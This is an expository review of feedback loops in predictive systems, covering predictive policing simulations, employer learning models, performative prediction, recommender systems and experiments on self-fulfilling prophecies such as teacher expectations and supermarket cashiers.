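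When the data contain both reported and discovered incidents, Ensign and colleagues discount only the discovered ones, because reports do not depend on where the officer went. In their urn simulations, the corrected shares moved to about the right level with or without reports. A police force could apply the correction without access to a vendor's code by filtering the records before they enter the software.

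The method needs an accurate log of patrols and at least some patrols in every area. If the officer visits an area ten times in 1,000 days and finds one incident, the correction multiplies that incident by 100, and a second chance find would double the estimate. If the officer never goes there, there is nothing to multiply. The correction also adjusts only for the number of visits, so if officers search more people per visit in A than in B, they will find more per visit and the corrected figures will still make A look worse. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy might fail if discoveries and reports do not track actual crime.

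### An employer that judges familiar groups better

Baek and Makhdoumi study an employer whose knowledge of a neglected group gets worse, rather than merely ceasing to improve as in the urn model. They build on Phelps's model of statistical discrimination, in which an employer's test is noisier for one group than for another, and let the noise depend on recent hiring. Employers learn to judge applications by seeing how similar people turn out, and past recruits can help assess others with the same background. But this knowledge goes out of date as staff leave and jobs change.

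Skill in every group follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The employer sees each applicant's skill plus random noise with variance σ². Because the employer knows that the signal is noisy, it divides the signal by 1 + σ² to estimate the applicant's skill, and hires anyone whose estimate is above a bar, τ. The share of the group that it hires is

q = Pr(Z > τ√(1 + σ²)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The noise in the next round is

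σ²(next) = 1/(Pq)ᵇ,

where P is the size of the group in arbitrary units and b sets how quickly hiring reduces the noise. More noise drags all the estimates towards the average. Since the bar is above the average, fewer people clear it, and the employer then knows even less about the group in the next round.

Baek and Makhdoumi plot a case with P = 12, τ = 1 and b = 1. An employer that could see skill perfectly would hire 16 percent of the group. In the model, hiring can hold steady at 6.7 percent, when the noise is about 1.24. Hiring moves to that level if the noise starts below about 1.99 and falls toward zero if it starts above. If two groups differ only in their starting noise, 1.9 for one and 2.1 for the other, the employer initially hires 4.4 percent of the first and 3.9 percent of the second. The first group's rate gradually rises to 6.7 percent, while the second's falls a little faster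 each round and is practically zero by the twelfth.

Small groups are at a disadvantage even if the employer starts out judging them equally well, because the same hiring rate produces fewer recruits to learn from. With the same bar and the same value of b, the formulas give:

| Size of group | Share hired in the steady state | Noise above which hiring dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.6% | 4.0 |
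| 12 | 6.7% | 2.0 |
| 11 | none | hiring always dies out |

With a threshold of this kind, a short, strong intervention works better than a long, mild one. Suppose that the employer has stopped hiring from the group of size 12 and a regulator steps in. If the employer hires 3 percent of the group every year for twenty years, the noise stays at 2.8. When the programme ends and the employer goes back to using its own judgement, it hires 2.6 percent, then 2.0 percent, and within a few more years nobody. Hiring 4.5 percent for a single year lowers the noise to 1.85, which is below the threshold, and hiring then recovers by itself. The single year involves less than a tenth as many jobs as the twenty-year programme.

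Regulators would not normally know where the threshold is. Baek and Makhdoumi show that it is enough to match the disadvantaged group's hiring rate, for one round, to that of another group already in its steady state. If the disadvantaged group has a steady state of its own, it will always reach it this way. If hiring collapses again afterwards, as it would for the group of size 11, no temporary reduction in noise could have had a lasting effect.

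The advice depends on how quickly old knowledge loses its value. In models where employers never forget what they learn from past hires, they learn as much from a hundred hires in one year as from one hire a year for a century, so a mild programme would work if it went on long enough. Baek and Makhdoumi show that their threshold does not change if knowledge fades gradually instead of vanishing after one round. But collapse is impossible if something keeps the noise below the threshold, for instance if the employer can apply what it has learned from other groups. The effect of noise also depends on where the employer sets the bar. An employer that wanted only to screen out the weakest applicants would set it below the average, and noise would then make it hire more people from a group it knew little about.

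To test their result outside their formulas, Baek and Makhdoumi simulated an employer that ranks 5,000 applicants a round with a standard statistical model, refitted each time to the latest recruits. When the target was to hire 30 percent, every run ended after 100 rounds either at zero or between 20 and 25 percent, and runs with little initial data tended to end at zero. They attribute this largely to the fitting method, which pulls the model's estimates towards zero when data are scarce, so that very few applicants appear to meet the hiring standard. The simulation supports the threshold for models that behave this way, but it is not evidence about how companies hire.

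In one extension, applicants can improve their skills through effort. Their effort falls towards zero as the noise becomes very large, because the employer can no longer recognise good candidates. Groups that began with the same abilities then end up with different skills, as in Coate and Loury's model, even though the employer never held a false belief about either group.

### Users who leave

People can also change a data set by leaving it. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, a service gives everyone the average answer, so the 400 users who want −1 are less likely to come back than the 600 who want +1.

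New users do not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose that 316 people join each side in every round, which is enough to keep two equal groups at 500 each. If the plus side starts with 600 users and the minus side with 400, the departure rule that Hashimoto and colleagues use gives 943 and 367 users after ten rounds. The minus side's share of the data has fallen from 40 to 28 percent. Only 51 of its 367 members have used the service before, and the rest have not yet experienced how badly it works for them.

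The company would not detect this from its main performance figure, the average loss per user. That figure falls from 0.96 to 0.81 over the ten rounds because a growing majority gets answers closer to what it wants. Meanwhile, the loss for a user on the minus side rises from 1.44 to 2.07.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose that the service should minimise the loss for its worst-served group rather than the average loss. In this example, the service answers 0 whatever the size of the groups. Everyone then has a loss of 1 and is equally likely to return, and the groups are almost equal in size again within five rounds. The majority gets slightly worse answers as a result. The remedy also assumes that people are more likely to stay when they are served better, and the service often has to apply it without knowing who belongs to which group.

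*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) distinguishes two reasons people may stop using a system. Users of a voice-recognition system may leave because it makes mistakes with their speech, whereas loan applicants may leave because the lender turns them down. Better predictions would help keep the voice-recognition users but might not keep the loan applicants, since accurate predictions can still lead to refusals. A group with lower incomes could therefore disappear from a lender's data even if the lender never misjudged anyone.

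### Performative prediction and stable points

Researchers use the term performative prediction for a prediction that changes the outcomes or the population it is about. Fybish and Susnjak credit it to Perdomo and colleagues, who supplied a notation that covers many different loops. Let θ stand for the settings of a model, and D(θ) for the data that the world produces once that model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, its performative risk is

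PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

This is the average loss on the data that the model itself brings about. Ordinary machine learning treats the data as fixed, so D does not depend on θ.

A stable point is a model that comes back unchanged when its owner retrains it on the data it has produced. In symbols, θₛ is stable if

θₛ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₛ).

Retraining looks for the best θ while holding the data fixed at D(θₛ). A stable model is therefore the best fit to the data that result from its own use, but using a different model might have had better consequences.

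A hypothetical bank can illustrate the difference. It charges a low interest rate to any group with a predicted default rate below 15 percent and a high interest rate to every other group. In each group, 10 percent of borrowers default at the low interest rate and 20 percent at the high one. Predictions of 10 and 20 percent are both stable, because each leads the bank to charge the interest rate at which that percentage of borrowers defaults. If the bank starts by predicting 14 percent for one group and 16 percent for another, retraining moves the predictions to 10 and 20 percent, where they stay.

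The outcome is unfair, since the groups are identical but the second pays more for credit and defaults twice as often. The bank is also wrong about the second group, at least if it takes 20 percent as a fact about what those borrowers are like, because it would have seen 10 percent if it had charged them the low rate. The 10 percent prediction would also be better by the bank's own standard of accuracy. If the bank measures loss as the squared difference between its prediction and what each borrower does (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), the performative risk is 0.16 at the 20 percent prediction and 0.09 at the 10 percent one. The bank will never find the better prediction by retraining, because each new fit uses data from the high interest rate.

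Some loops have no stable point. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospitals that predict which patients are likely to return soon after discharge and give those patients extra care. For example, patients might return 30 percent of the time without extra care and 10 percent of the time with it, and a hospital might provide the care whenever the prediction is above 20 percent. If the model predicts 30 percent, the hospital provides the care and only 10 percent return. The retrained model then predicts 10 percent, the hospital withdraws the care, and the return rate goes back up to 30 percent. The prediction is wrong every time, but the high predictions are useful because they lead the hospital to help. They contrast this with predictions of death in intensive care, which may lead doctors to withdraw treatment and so bring about the death. Because those predictions then come true, a hospital that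 compared the two models by accuracy alone would prefer the harmful one.

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) studies what happens to a model's errors over many rounds of retraining when some of the data reflect its earlier predictions. Under the conditions of the paper's main theorem, the errors either shrink towards zero or spread out without limit. The paper identifies errors that shrink to zero with a positive feedback loop, which can arise when people use the predictions heavily and follow them closely. In one example, a model of house prices learns from purchases it recommended. If every buyer paid exactly what the model predicted, any starting price would be stable and produce no error, even if it was far too high. A falling error rate is normally a sign that a model is improving, but in a loop it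 can also mean that people have started to do what the model predicts.

### What makes a loop run away or correct itself

Whether an initial error grows or fades depends partly on how strongly the world responds to it. Suppose that a bank overestimates a group's default rate by 10 points and that the resulting interest rate raises actual defaults by 5 points. After retraining, the prediction is 5 points too high, then 2.5, and the error dies away. If the higher interest rate instead raised defaults by 12 points, the error would grow to 12 points and then to 14.4, until some limit stopped it. The other models in this section depend on assumptions of their own:

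| Assumption about | The loop tends to run away if | The loop tends to correct itself if |
|---|---|---|
| Areas with few patrols | Only officers' discoveries enter the data | Public reports or random inspections also enter the data |
| Use of records | Officials compare raw totals | Officials allow for the number of checks |
| Unfamiliar applicants | The employer's judgement can worsen without limit | Experience with other groups limits the error |
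| Badly served users | They leave, and the service minimises average loss | The service protects whichever group it serves worst |
| People under scrutiny | They behave as before | They offend less because of the scrutiny |

Economists have argued most about deterrence, the last row of the table. *Against Judgment* (Barnes 2008), a review of Harcourt's book, describes a model by Knowles, Persico and Todd in which police search whichever group of motorists yields more drugs. Members of that group respond by carrying drugs less often, until a search of either group is equally likely to succeed. In the example at the start of this section, the minority's rate would fall from 12 to 10 percent, and the police would have no reason to shift any more searches. That would stop the ratchet but not reverse it. If police kept dividing their searches in proportion to past catches, the minority would keep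 the excess of searches it had by then.

Harcourt replies that how everyone else responds matters too. Suppose the extra searches cut the minority's rate only from 12 to 11 percent, while other drivers notice that police are ignoring them and their rate rises from 10 to 10.5 percent. Because the minority is a fifth of all drivers, the overall rate rises from 10.4 to 10.6 percent. Profiling would then increase the crime it was meant to reduce, even though police were still searching the group with the higher rate.

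Margalioth (2008), in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, objects that the ratchet assumes no deterrence and requires the police to make an obvious mistake. If they want to find as many drugs as possible and believe that the minority offends more, they should search only the minority from the beginning, rather than gradually increase its share of searches. By the same logic, a department in the urn model that cared only about the number of discoveries would do best to send every patrol to the area with the 11 percent rate, so the runaway is a failure only if the aim is to match patrols to crime.

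This is a good objection to the ratchet as an account of rational police officers, and Barnes notes that Harcourt later accepted that the ratchet does not fit rational choice theory. The objection is weaker when software or a budget formula divides resources in proportion to past records, because such a rule will increase the share step by step whether or not anyone would choose that result. Barnes thinks the ratchet is avoidable because it depends on police treating a skewed sample as fair, and they could instead limit their use of such data or collect an unbiased sample.

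The theory cannot establish which of these responses is typical. In *Against Prediction*, Harcourt acknowledges that American data on police searches lack reliable measures of how often each group offends and how strongly it responds to policing. Without these measures, nobody can tell precisely from the search records whether a ratchet is operating on the roads.

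## Simulations on city data

Researchers who lack reliable figures on offending can assume some and simulate what would follow. The urn model did this for one officer and two areas. A simulation on city data uses hundreds of map squares or neighbourhoods, and months or years of crimes that come from police files or from a computer. It then repeats a daily cycle:

1. A forecasting rule ranks the areas, using the crimes recorded so far.
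2. Simulated officers go to the areas at the top of the ranking.
3. The computer adds some of the day's crimes to the record, including a larger share of those that happen near officers.
4. The next day's forecast uses the longer record.

The researchers choose how much extra crime the officers record in step 3, so they cannot use the simulation to estimate how much real officers would record. They can use it to test whether a loop follows from their assumptions and, by changing one assumption at a time, to find which ones the loop depends on. Some of the best-known results come from runs that leave out step 3, and these runs can reveal a bias but contain no loop.

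### A forecasting rule from seismology

Most of these studies use some version of a rule published by the developers of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of predictive policing software. Seismologists use similar rules to forecast aftershocks. In the crime version, each recorded crime raises the forecast for its area for a while, on the theory that burglars return to places they know and that gang attacks provoke retaliation. Ensign and colleagues give a simple form, in which the predicted crime rate in area r on day t is

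λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω · e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here μᵣ is the area's background rate, and the sum runs over the area's past crimes, where tᵢ is the day of crime i. The parameter θ is the number of further crimes that each crime is expected to trigger, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose θ is 0.3, ω is 0.1 and the background rate is 0.05 crimes a day. A crime yesterday adds 0.027 to today's forecast, a crime ten days ago adds 0.011, and a crime thirty days ago adds 0.0015. A square with all three crimes has a forecast of about 0.09, nearly double the 0.05 forecast for a square with no past crimes.

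The formula uses recorded crimes and no data on race or income, and PredPol's founders called it race-neutral. But if a patrol finds a drug offence only because it followed a forecast, that offence raises the next forecast as much as one that a resident phoned in.

### Biased records without a loop

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac applied the rule to drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in areas outside them. To estimate where people used drugs, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of computer-generated residents who match the city's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was about equally common in every racial group and spread fairly evenly across the city.

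They then made a forecast for every day of 2011 and noted which squares the software would have flagged for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and residents of other races at 1.5 times the white rate.

Lum and Isaac found this twofold disparity, the study's best-known result, without simulating a feedback loop. At this stage, they used only the real police records and assumed that extra patrols would not change the number of crimes discovered. The result shows that a forecast can reproduce an existing disparity, but it does not show whether the disparity would grow.

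PredPol has said that it does not use drug offences or arrests in its forecasts. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum explained that the Oakland data also included crime reports that led to no arrest. Lum and Isaac chose drug crime because health surveys provide a separate measure of it.

Other critics objected that the estimate places drug users at home, although they may use drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. This only partly answers the objection, because if buyers travel to a street market from all over the city, police will find more possession there even if they patrol every area equally.

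The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, noted that the Oakland study did not use actual predictions supplied to a police force. It added that few independent reviews of such software existed because the companies had not released their raw data.

Vendors also argue that their systems rely on crimes reported by victims. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tests whether this solves the problem, using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. The survey asked whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The share of victims who had told the police ranged from 13 percent in the district of Usaquén to 33 percent in Antonio Nariño and Usme.

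The researchers generated six years of synthetic crimes to match each district's victimisation rate, then deleted crimes at random to match its reporting rate. Each day, a rule adapted from earthquake forecasting picked the 50 squares with the highest forecasts, about 6 percent of the city's area. When the rule used every crime, each district received about the right number of hot spots. When it used only the reported crimes, Usaquén received 20 percent of the hot spots it should have had, while Kennedy, where 28 percent of victims go to the police, received 126 percent.

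Usaquén's reporting rate is more than half the city average of 22.7 percent, yet the district lost four-fifths of its hot spots. The cut-off magnifies the error, because a square that drops from 50th to 51st place gets no patrol.

Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the true number, but the rule still often picked the wrong squares, because the correction raises every forecast in a district by the same factor while the missing crimes are spread unevenly among its squares. A simple moving average of past crimes led to similar errors, which suggests that the problem comes from the records, not the earthquake formula.

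The errors did not follow class lines. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, and the districts with too many hot spots included middle-class and working-class ones.

Patrols had no effect on the records in this simulation, so it also shows bias without a feedback loop. But the survey shows how far a real city can depart from the urn model's assumption that reports are proportional to crime.

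### Letting patrols add to the record

Lum and Isaac included the missing step in a second run. Wherever the software sent a patrol, they increased the number of recorded crimes by 20 percent and used the extra crimes in later forecasts. The forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the targeted squares, compared with the run without extra crimes. The extra crimes therefore amplified the difference in predicted crime between squares, but Lum and Isaac reported the racial disparity only for the first run.

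The 20 percent was an assumption, and it limits the loop. A square patrolled every day ends up with 1.2 times the records it would otherwise have had, whereas in the urn the excess can keep growing. The result does not depend on the disputed estimate of drug use, however. Lum points out in the HRDAG replies that extra discoveries in targeted areas would skew even a perfectly representative record.

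In *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* (2022), Chapman, Grylls and colleagues scattered simulated crimes at random over a grid of 1,600 squares, so that no square was more dangerous than another. Each crime had at least a 30 percent chance of being recorded, and that chance rose with the crime forecast for its square, to represent the extra police. The feedback loop was visible by day 10. By day 48 the squares had separated into a group with many recorded crimes and a group with few, although crime was still random across the grid.

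Chapman and colleagues blame the model itself, because it assumes that one crime leads to others nearby. They argue that a random cluster of crimes attracts police, who record more crimes there, and the data begin to resemble the theory. But two of their tests suggest that the main cause is how crimes are recorded. When they removed the police from the simulation, the same rule correctly treated the crimes as random. When they raised the basic chance of recording a crime and reduced the bonus for police presence, the two groups did not form. They did not run a different forecasting rule on the same random crimes, which would directly test whether this one is to blame.

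Another explanation, suggested by Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, is that police who can visit only a fixed number of areas will create hot spots whatever the model. Suppose every square has ten crimes a day, and police record three without a patrol and six with one. If a lottery sends ten patrols to ten squares on the first day, those squares will have twice as many records as the rest by evening. Any rule that ranks squares by past records will then send the patrols back to the same ten the next day.

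This argument may not explain Chapman and colleagues' result. Semsar and colleagues say that simulation sent police to the ten top-ranked areas, but Chapman and colleagues describe a bonus that rises gradually with the forecast. The argument does apply to any police force that patrols only the areas at the top of its list, even if it makes the list by hand.

### Predictive and ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore

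A feedback loop in predictive policing is a reason to avoid the software only if the alternative is better. The usual alternative is hot-spot policing, in which a department maps recent crimes and patrols the areas where they are most concentrated. Semsar and colleagues compared the two in Baltimore, where police began adopting predictive software around 2018.

The simulations compared the earthquake-style rule with two versions of a density map, one based on crimes from the past month and the other on crimes from a year or more. The map places a small mound over each recorded crime and adds up the mounds, so the highest points mark the greatest concentrations.

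The simulation began on 1 January 2019 and ran for 300 days, using real police records as the true crimes. On the first day, all three methods had the full record of the previous year. After that, they learned only of crimes that simulated officers detected or residents reported. With k officers in a neighbourhood, the chance that they would detect a given crime there was

1 − (1 − 0.5)ᵏ,

which is 50 percent for one officer, 75 percent for two and 88 percent for three. Semsar and colleagues tried eight settings, with 40 or 400 officers, with residents reporting 40 percent of crimes or none, and with all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each setting 20 times.

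The earthquake-style rule did best on average over the 300 days. It led officers to the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It produced the smallest difference between the average shares of police that Black and white neighbourhoods received in five settings, and the smallest difference in police relative to crime in six. It also distributed officers most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six settings.

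But its lead tended to shrink. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which each kind of inequality grew during the simulation:

| Inequality | Earthquake-style rule | One-month map | Long-term map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Between Black and white neighbourhoods, share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |

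Inequality also tended to change fastest under the earthquake-style rule, although the racial difference in police shares usually changed fastest under the one-month map. By the last day, the long-term map was the most accurate method in six settings. Semsar and colleagues think the fairness ranking might also change in a longer simulation, but they did not run one.

The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes the data covered. The earthquake-style rule increasingly directed officers to Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes. With all crimes included, most of the places it over-policed relative to their crime were white, such as Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations.

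Such a shift can make a bias seem to disappear. If officers begin mostly in Black neighbourhoods and gradually move to white ones, the racial difference falls to zero and then grows in the other direction. Semsar and colleagues found that in every case where a racial difference narrowed, attention was moving towards a different group from the one that started with more police. They therefore suspect that inequality would eventually have grown in these cases too.

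The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison without a loop. Officers' discoveries entered the data in all eight settings, so some of the growth in inequality might have happened without one. Real crime varies with the seasons, and the methods no longer had the full crime record after the first day, which could have changed the distribution of patrols by itself. Semsar and colleagues say they stopped at 300 days because longer runs would make it harder to separate the loop's effects from changes in crime.

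The simulations treat police records as a complete list of crimes and apply the same reporting rate to every neighbourhood, although the Bogotá study found that differences in reporting can greatly distort forecasts. They also leave out deterrence, which could weaken or even reverse the feedback loop. Only evidence from real patrols, such as those in a randomised trial in Los Angeles, can show whether deterrence reduces recorded crime by more than the added police presence increases it.

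### Separating retraining from the recommendations

Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) simulated restaurant recommendations in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*. They compared a system that retrains every week with an otherwise identical one that trains only once, a comparison the Baltimore study lacks. Both systems influence where people eat, but only the first learns from the visits that follow its own recommendations.

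The simulations used phone location records from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago. They included 4,000 residents in each area (8,000 in Chicago), with equal numbers from neighbourhoods in each quarter of the income range. Residents kept their real schedules for about three simulated years, but on each trip for food they chose from up to 20 recommended venues within reach.

Weng and colleagues measured the share of venues that no simulated resident had visited in the past three months, and how unevenly residents shared venues with people from the four income groups. The second measure is 0 for someone who spends equal time around all four groups and 1 for someone who meets only one. A person whose time is divided 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent scores 0.27. In Boston, the average for people's real visits was 0.291, and the simulations gave these results:

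| What the system recommends | Unvisited venues, trained once | Unvisited venues, retrained weekly | Segregation, trained once | Segregation, retrained weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places the person already visits most | 15.1% | 45.8% | 0.307 | 0.353 |
| Places similar to those the person visits | 5.1% | 21.0% | 0.283 | 0.283 |
| Places popular with similar people | 19.3% | 61.8% | 0.250 | 0.225 |
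| Places where people usually go next | 12.0% | 47.1% | 0.209 | 0.182 |

In the first row, retraining accounts for 30.7 of the 45.8 percentage points of unvisited venues, or 67 percent. Its share ranged from 55 to 75 percent across all four areas and all four methods. In this comparison, neither retraining nor the recommendations themselves explain the whole loss.

Retraining increased segregation when the system recommended people's own favourite places, made almost no difference under the second method, and reduced it under the last two. The system based on similar people brought income groups together partly by sending everyone to the same venues, which is also why it left more venues empty than any other method. A loop can therefore reduce one disparity while increasing another.

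The loss of venues depends heavily on two assumptions. The retrained system uses only the past four months of visits, so a venue with no simulated visitors in that time drops out of the recommendations. In the main runs, residents also always follow the recommendations, so nobody rediscovers the venue. When Weng and colleagues let residents in Boston ignore some of the recommendations and go to the places they had visited in real life, fewer venues went unvisited. These independent visits play the same role as calls from the public in the urn model.

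A venue counted as unvisited could also stay open, because the study counts only visits by simulated residents, and tens of thousands of other people in the location data continue to visit the same venues. The figures show how a retrained system could neglect a restaurant, but not how many restaurants would lose enough customers to close.

Weng and colleagues made a small change to the rankings in Boston, giving less popular venues extra weight. The number of unvisited venues fell by 54 to 75 percent, depending on the method. The systems also became up to 15 percent less accurate at predicting where people had gone before the recommendations began. A company that judged the change only by this standard accuracy test would miss the drop in unvisited venues.

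## Experiments and natural experiments with people

The researchers programmed the simulated diners to eat where the software sent them, so only studies of real people can show how much an expectation or a recommendation changes behavior. Psychologists and economists have run such studies since the 1960s, usually testing one link of the loop at a time. Some studies start with a belief about a person and measure how others treat that person. Others vary the treatment and measure performance, or vary what people see and measure what they come to believe.

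### Job interviews

Word, Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *The nonverbal mediation of self-fulfilling prophecies in interracial interaction*, ran two experiments on job interviews. In one, white participants interviewed Black and white applicants who gave standardised answers. With the Black applicants, the interviewers showed less "immediacy", meaning behaviour that brings people together, such as sitting close. They also ended those interviews sooner and made more speech errors.

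In the other experiment, the researchers trained interviewers to use either the warmer manner or the cooler one. Judges gave lower ratings to applicants whose interviewers used the cooler manner. Those applicants also sat further away and thought the interviewer less adequate and less friendly. Everyone in this experiment was white, so a difference between Black and white applicants cannot explain the result.

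The two halves of the loop fit together well, but no single interview contained both. In one experiment, the applicants gave standardised answers and so had little chance to do worse. In the other, the interviewers were cool because they had been told to be. Word and colleagues also assumed, without measuring it, that a negative stereotype caused the interviewers' manner. Dovidio, Kawakami and Gaertner (2002) measured white participants' racial attitudes in *Implicit and Explicit Prejudice and Interracial Interaction*, and found that the attitudes people reported predicted bias in how they spoke to a Black partner compared with a white one.

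### The dispute over teachers' expectations

The best-known test of whether a false expectation can come true is a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. According to *20 psychological principles for teachers #11 Expectations*, they gave pupils a disguised IQ test and told the teachers that certain children were likely to "spurt" that year. They had picked those children, about a fifth of the school, at random. When they retested everyone at the end of the study, these children had gained more than the rest.

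Other researchers soon questioned the result. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* (2021), Rosenthal repeated the experiment at a school in another part of the country and found no benefit. Jussim and Harber (2005), who reviewed 35 years of research in *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, counted only slightly more than a third of the replications as successes. That sounds like a failure, but if expectations had no effect, chance would produce a significant gain in only about one study in forty. A third is more like what one would see if the effect were real but small and many of the studies had too few pupils to detect it. (If researchers left failed attempts unpublished, the true success rate is lower.)

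Estimates of the effect's size vary widely. Reviewers often express it as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of scores. Rosenthal and Rubin put d at 0.70 in 1978, Raudenbush at 0.11 in 1984 and Hattie at 0.43 in 2009. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, as most IQ tests have, these equal gains of about 10, 2 and 6 points. Jussim and Harber's own estimate, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2, corresponds to roughly 3 to 6 points.

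Jussim and Harber also concluded that the effects do not build up much over time or from one teacher to the next, and are more likely to fade. In a feedback loop, an error that only partly fulfils itself dies away, as with the hypothetical bank that overestimated a group's defaults. If a teacher's 10-point overestimate raises a pupil's score by 2 points, and later teachers base their expectations on the score, the pupil never gains more than 2.5 points in total. But if each new teacher reads the original overestimate in the pupil's file, the pupil could gain 2 points every year. A written label may therefore be more harmful than a teacher's opinion, although the experiments did not compare the two.

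Suppose a teacher expects Anna to do better than Ben, and she does. The teacher may have encouraged Anna more, or may have noticed that she was already the better reader. School records look the same either way. Jussim and Harber argue that expectations may predict results more because teachers are accurate than because the expectations fulfil themselves. In a chapter called *Teacher Expectations*, Jussim describes classroom effects as "generally weak, fragile, and fleeting", though in a 2007 encyclopedia entry with the same title, Jussim allows that they are "occasionally large".

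The exceptions may matter most for stereotypes, because Jussim and Harber thought that powerful effects might occur selectively among pupils from stigmatised groups. A small average effect would not rule this out. If the effect size (d) were 1.0 for a tenth of pupils and 0.1 for the rest, the average would be 0.19.

Education Next's *The Power of Teacher Expectations* gives the loop a larger role. It argues that pupils may adjust their own expectations to match a teacher's, and that teachers may move time and attention away from pupils they expect little of, so that results move closer to what the teacher expected. These mechanisms are plausible, and Jussim and Harber accept that self-fulfilling prophecies occur. The two sides disagree about how often the effects are large enough to explain a lasting gap between groups, and the average effect is too small to explain a big one.

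### Cashiers under different managers

In a natural experiment, something other than the researchers assigns people to different conditions almost at random. *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Glover, Pallais and Pariente, 2017) uses one from a French supermarket chain. New cashiers on six-month contracts could not ask for particular shifts. A computer program set their hours to match expected demand, so the same cashier worked under different managers on different days without choosing them.

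The study covered 204 cashiers in 34 stores and 4,371 of their working days. An outside organisation classified the cashiers by name and counted 28 percent as minority, meaning of North African or sub-Saharan African origin. The managers took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone sorts names and other words to two sides of a screen. Managers got a higher bias score if they sorted faster when North African names shared a side with words such as "incompetent" than when French names did. By this measure, two-thirds of the managers had a moderate or severe bias.

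A manager with a high score might also be a bad manager in general. Glover and colleagues therefore measured how minority cashiers' performance changed from one manager to another, and subtracted the change among majority cashiers. The table shows the effect of a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher:

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
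| Absence | 1.6% of days | 1 percentage point higher |
| Time at work, compared with the schedule | about as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds longer |

Except for the effect on absence, these effects are individually small, but they add up. On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 9 percent more customers than majority cashiers. Over all days, the two groups performed about equally. The 9 percent figure is less certain than the other estimates because the data include fewer than 500 working days under unbiased managers.

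The company had little reason to notice the problem. A comparison of group averages would have shown no gap. Most of the cashiers under biased managers belonged to the majority, so those managers did not have worse results overall.

Glover and colleagues suspect that the chain held minority applicants to a higher hiring standard, despite the equal averages. If it hired minority applicants only when it expected them to perform as well as its other cashiers, and biased managers then lowered their performance, those it hired must have been better to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that minority cashiers may instead have saved their effort for days with unbiased managers.

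To find out why performance fell, the researchers surveyed former cashiers by telephone, and half responded. Minority cashiers did not report that biased managers disliked them or gave them worse registers. Biased managers were less likely to ask them to clean, the least popular task. Glover and colleagues think that these managers interacted less with minority cashiers, much as Word and colleagues' interviewers cut their interviews short.

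The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. To measure contact, the researchers asked cashiers whether they remembered each manager. Minority cashiers were 1.5 percentage points less likely to remember a manager whose bias score was one standard deviation higher, and cashiers scanned 1.5 more items a minute under managers they remembered. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 items a minute, less than a tenth of the 0.28-item effect in the table. The explanation may still be right, because memory is a crude measure of contact.

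The managers took the bias test about 17 months after the working days in the study, so bad experiences with minority staff could have raised their scores and inflated the estimated effects. Glover and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because most managers had already worked with hundreds of cashiers over more than ten years. Errors in the test probably make the estimated effects too small instead. When people retake the test, their scores correlate at only about 0.56, which would shrink the estimates by a factor of about 1.8.

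The chain used performance figures and managers' opinions to decide which cashiers would get a longer contract, and 30 to 40 percent got one. These decisions could have completed a feedback loop, but Glover and colleagues had no data on who received the offers. Even with that data, the effect of bias would have been hard to isolate, because most cashiers worked under a similar mix of managers over six months.

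### Pictures and beliefs

Data can also change people's beliefs about groups they never meet. Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, searched Google Images for "person" in the main local language of 37 countries, then repeated the search three months later in 52. Men made up a larger share of the results in countries with more gender inequality. The correlation was about 0.5 both times, but it does not show how the inequality gets into the results.

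They then showed 130 Americans image results for four obscure trades, including lapidary (a gem-cutter) and peruker (a wig-maker). For some trades, 90 percent of the people pictured were men, and for others half were. Participants then judged whether a man or a woman was more likely to do the job, and chose a woman 31 percent of the time after the mostly male results and 58 percent after the balanced ones. They also had to choose between a male and a female candidate, and the balanced results raised the chance of choosing the woman by about 24 percentage points.

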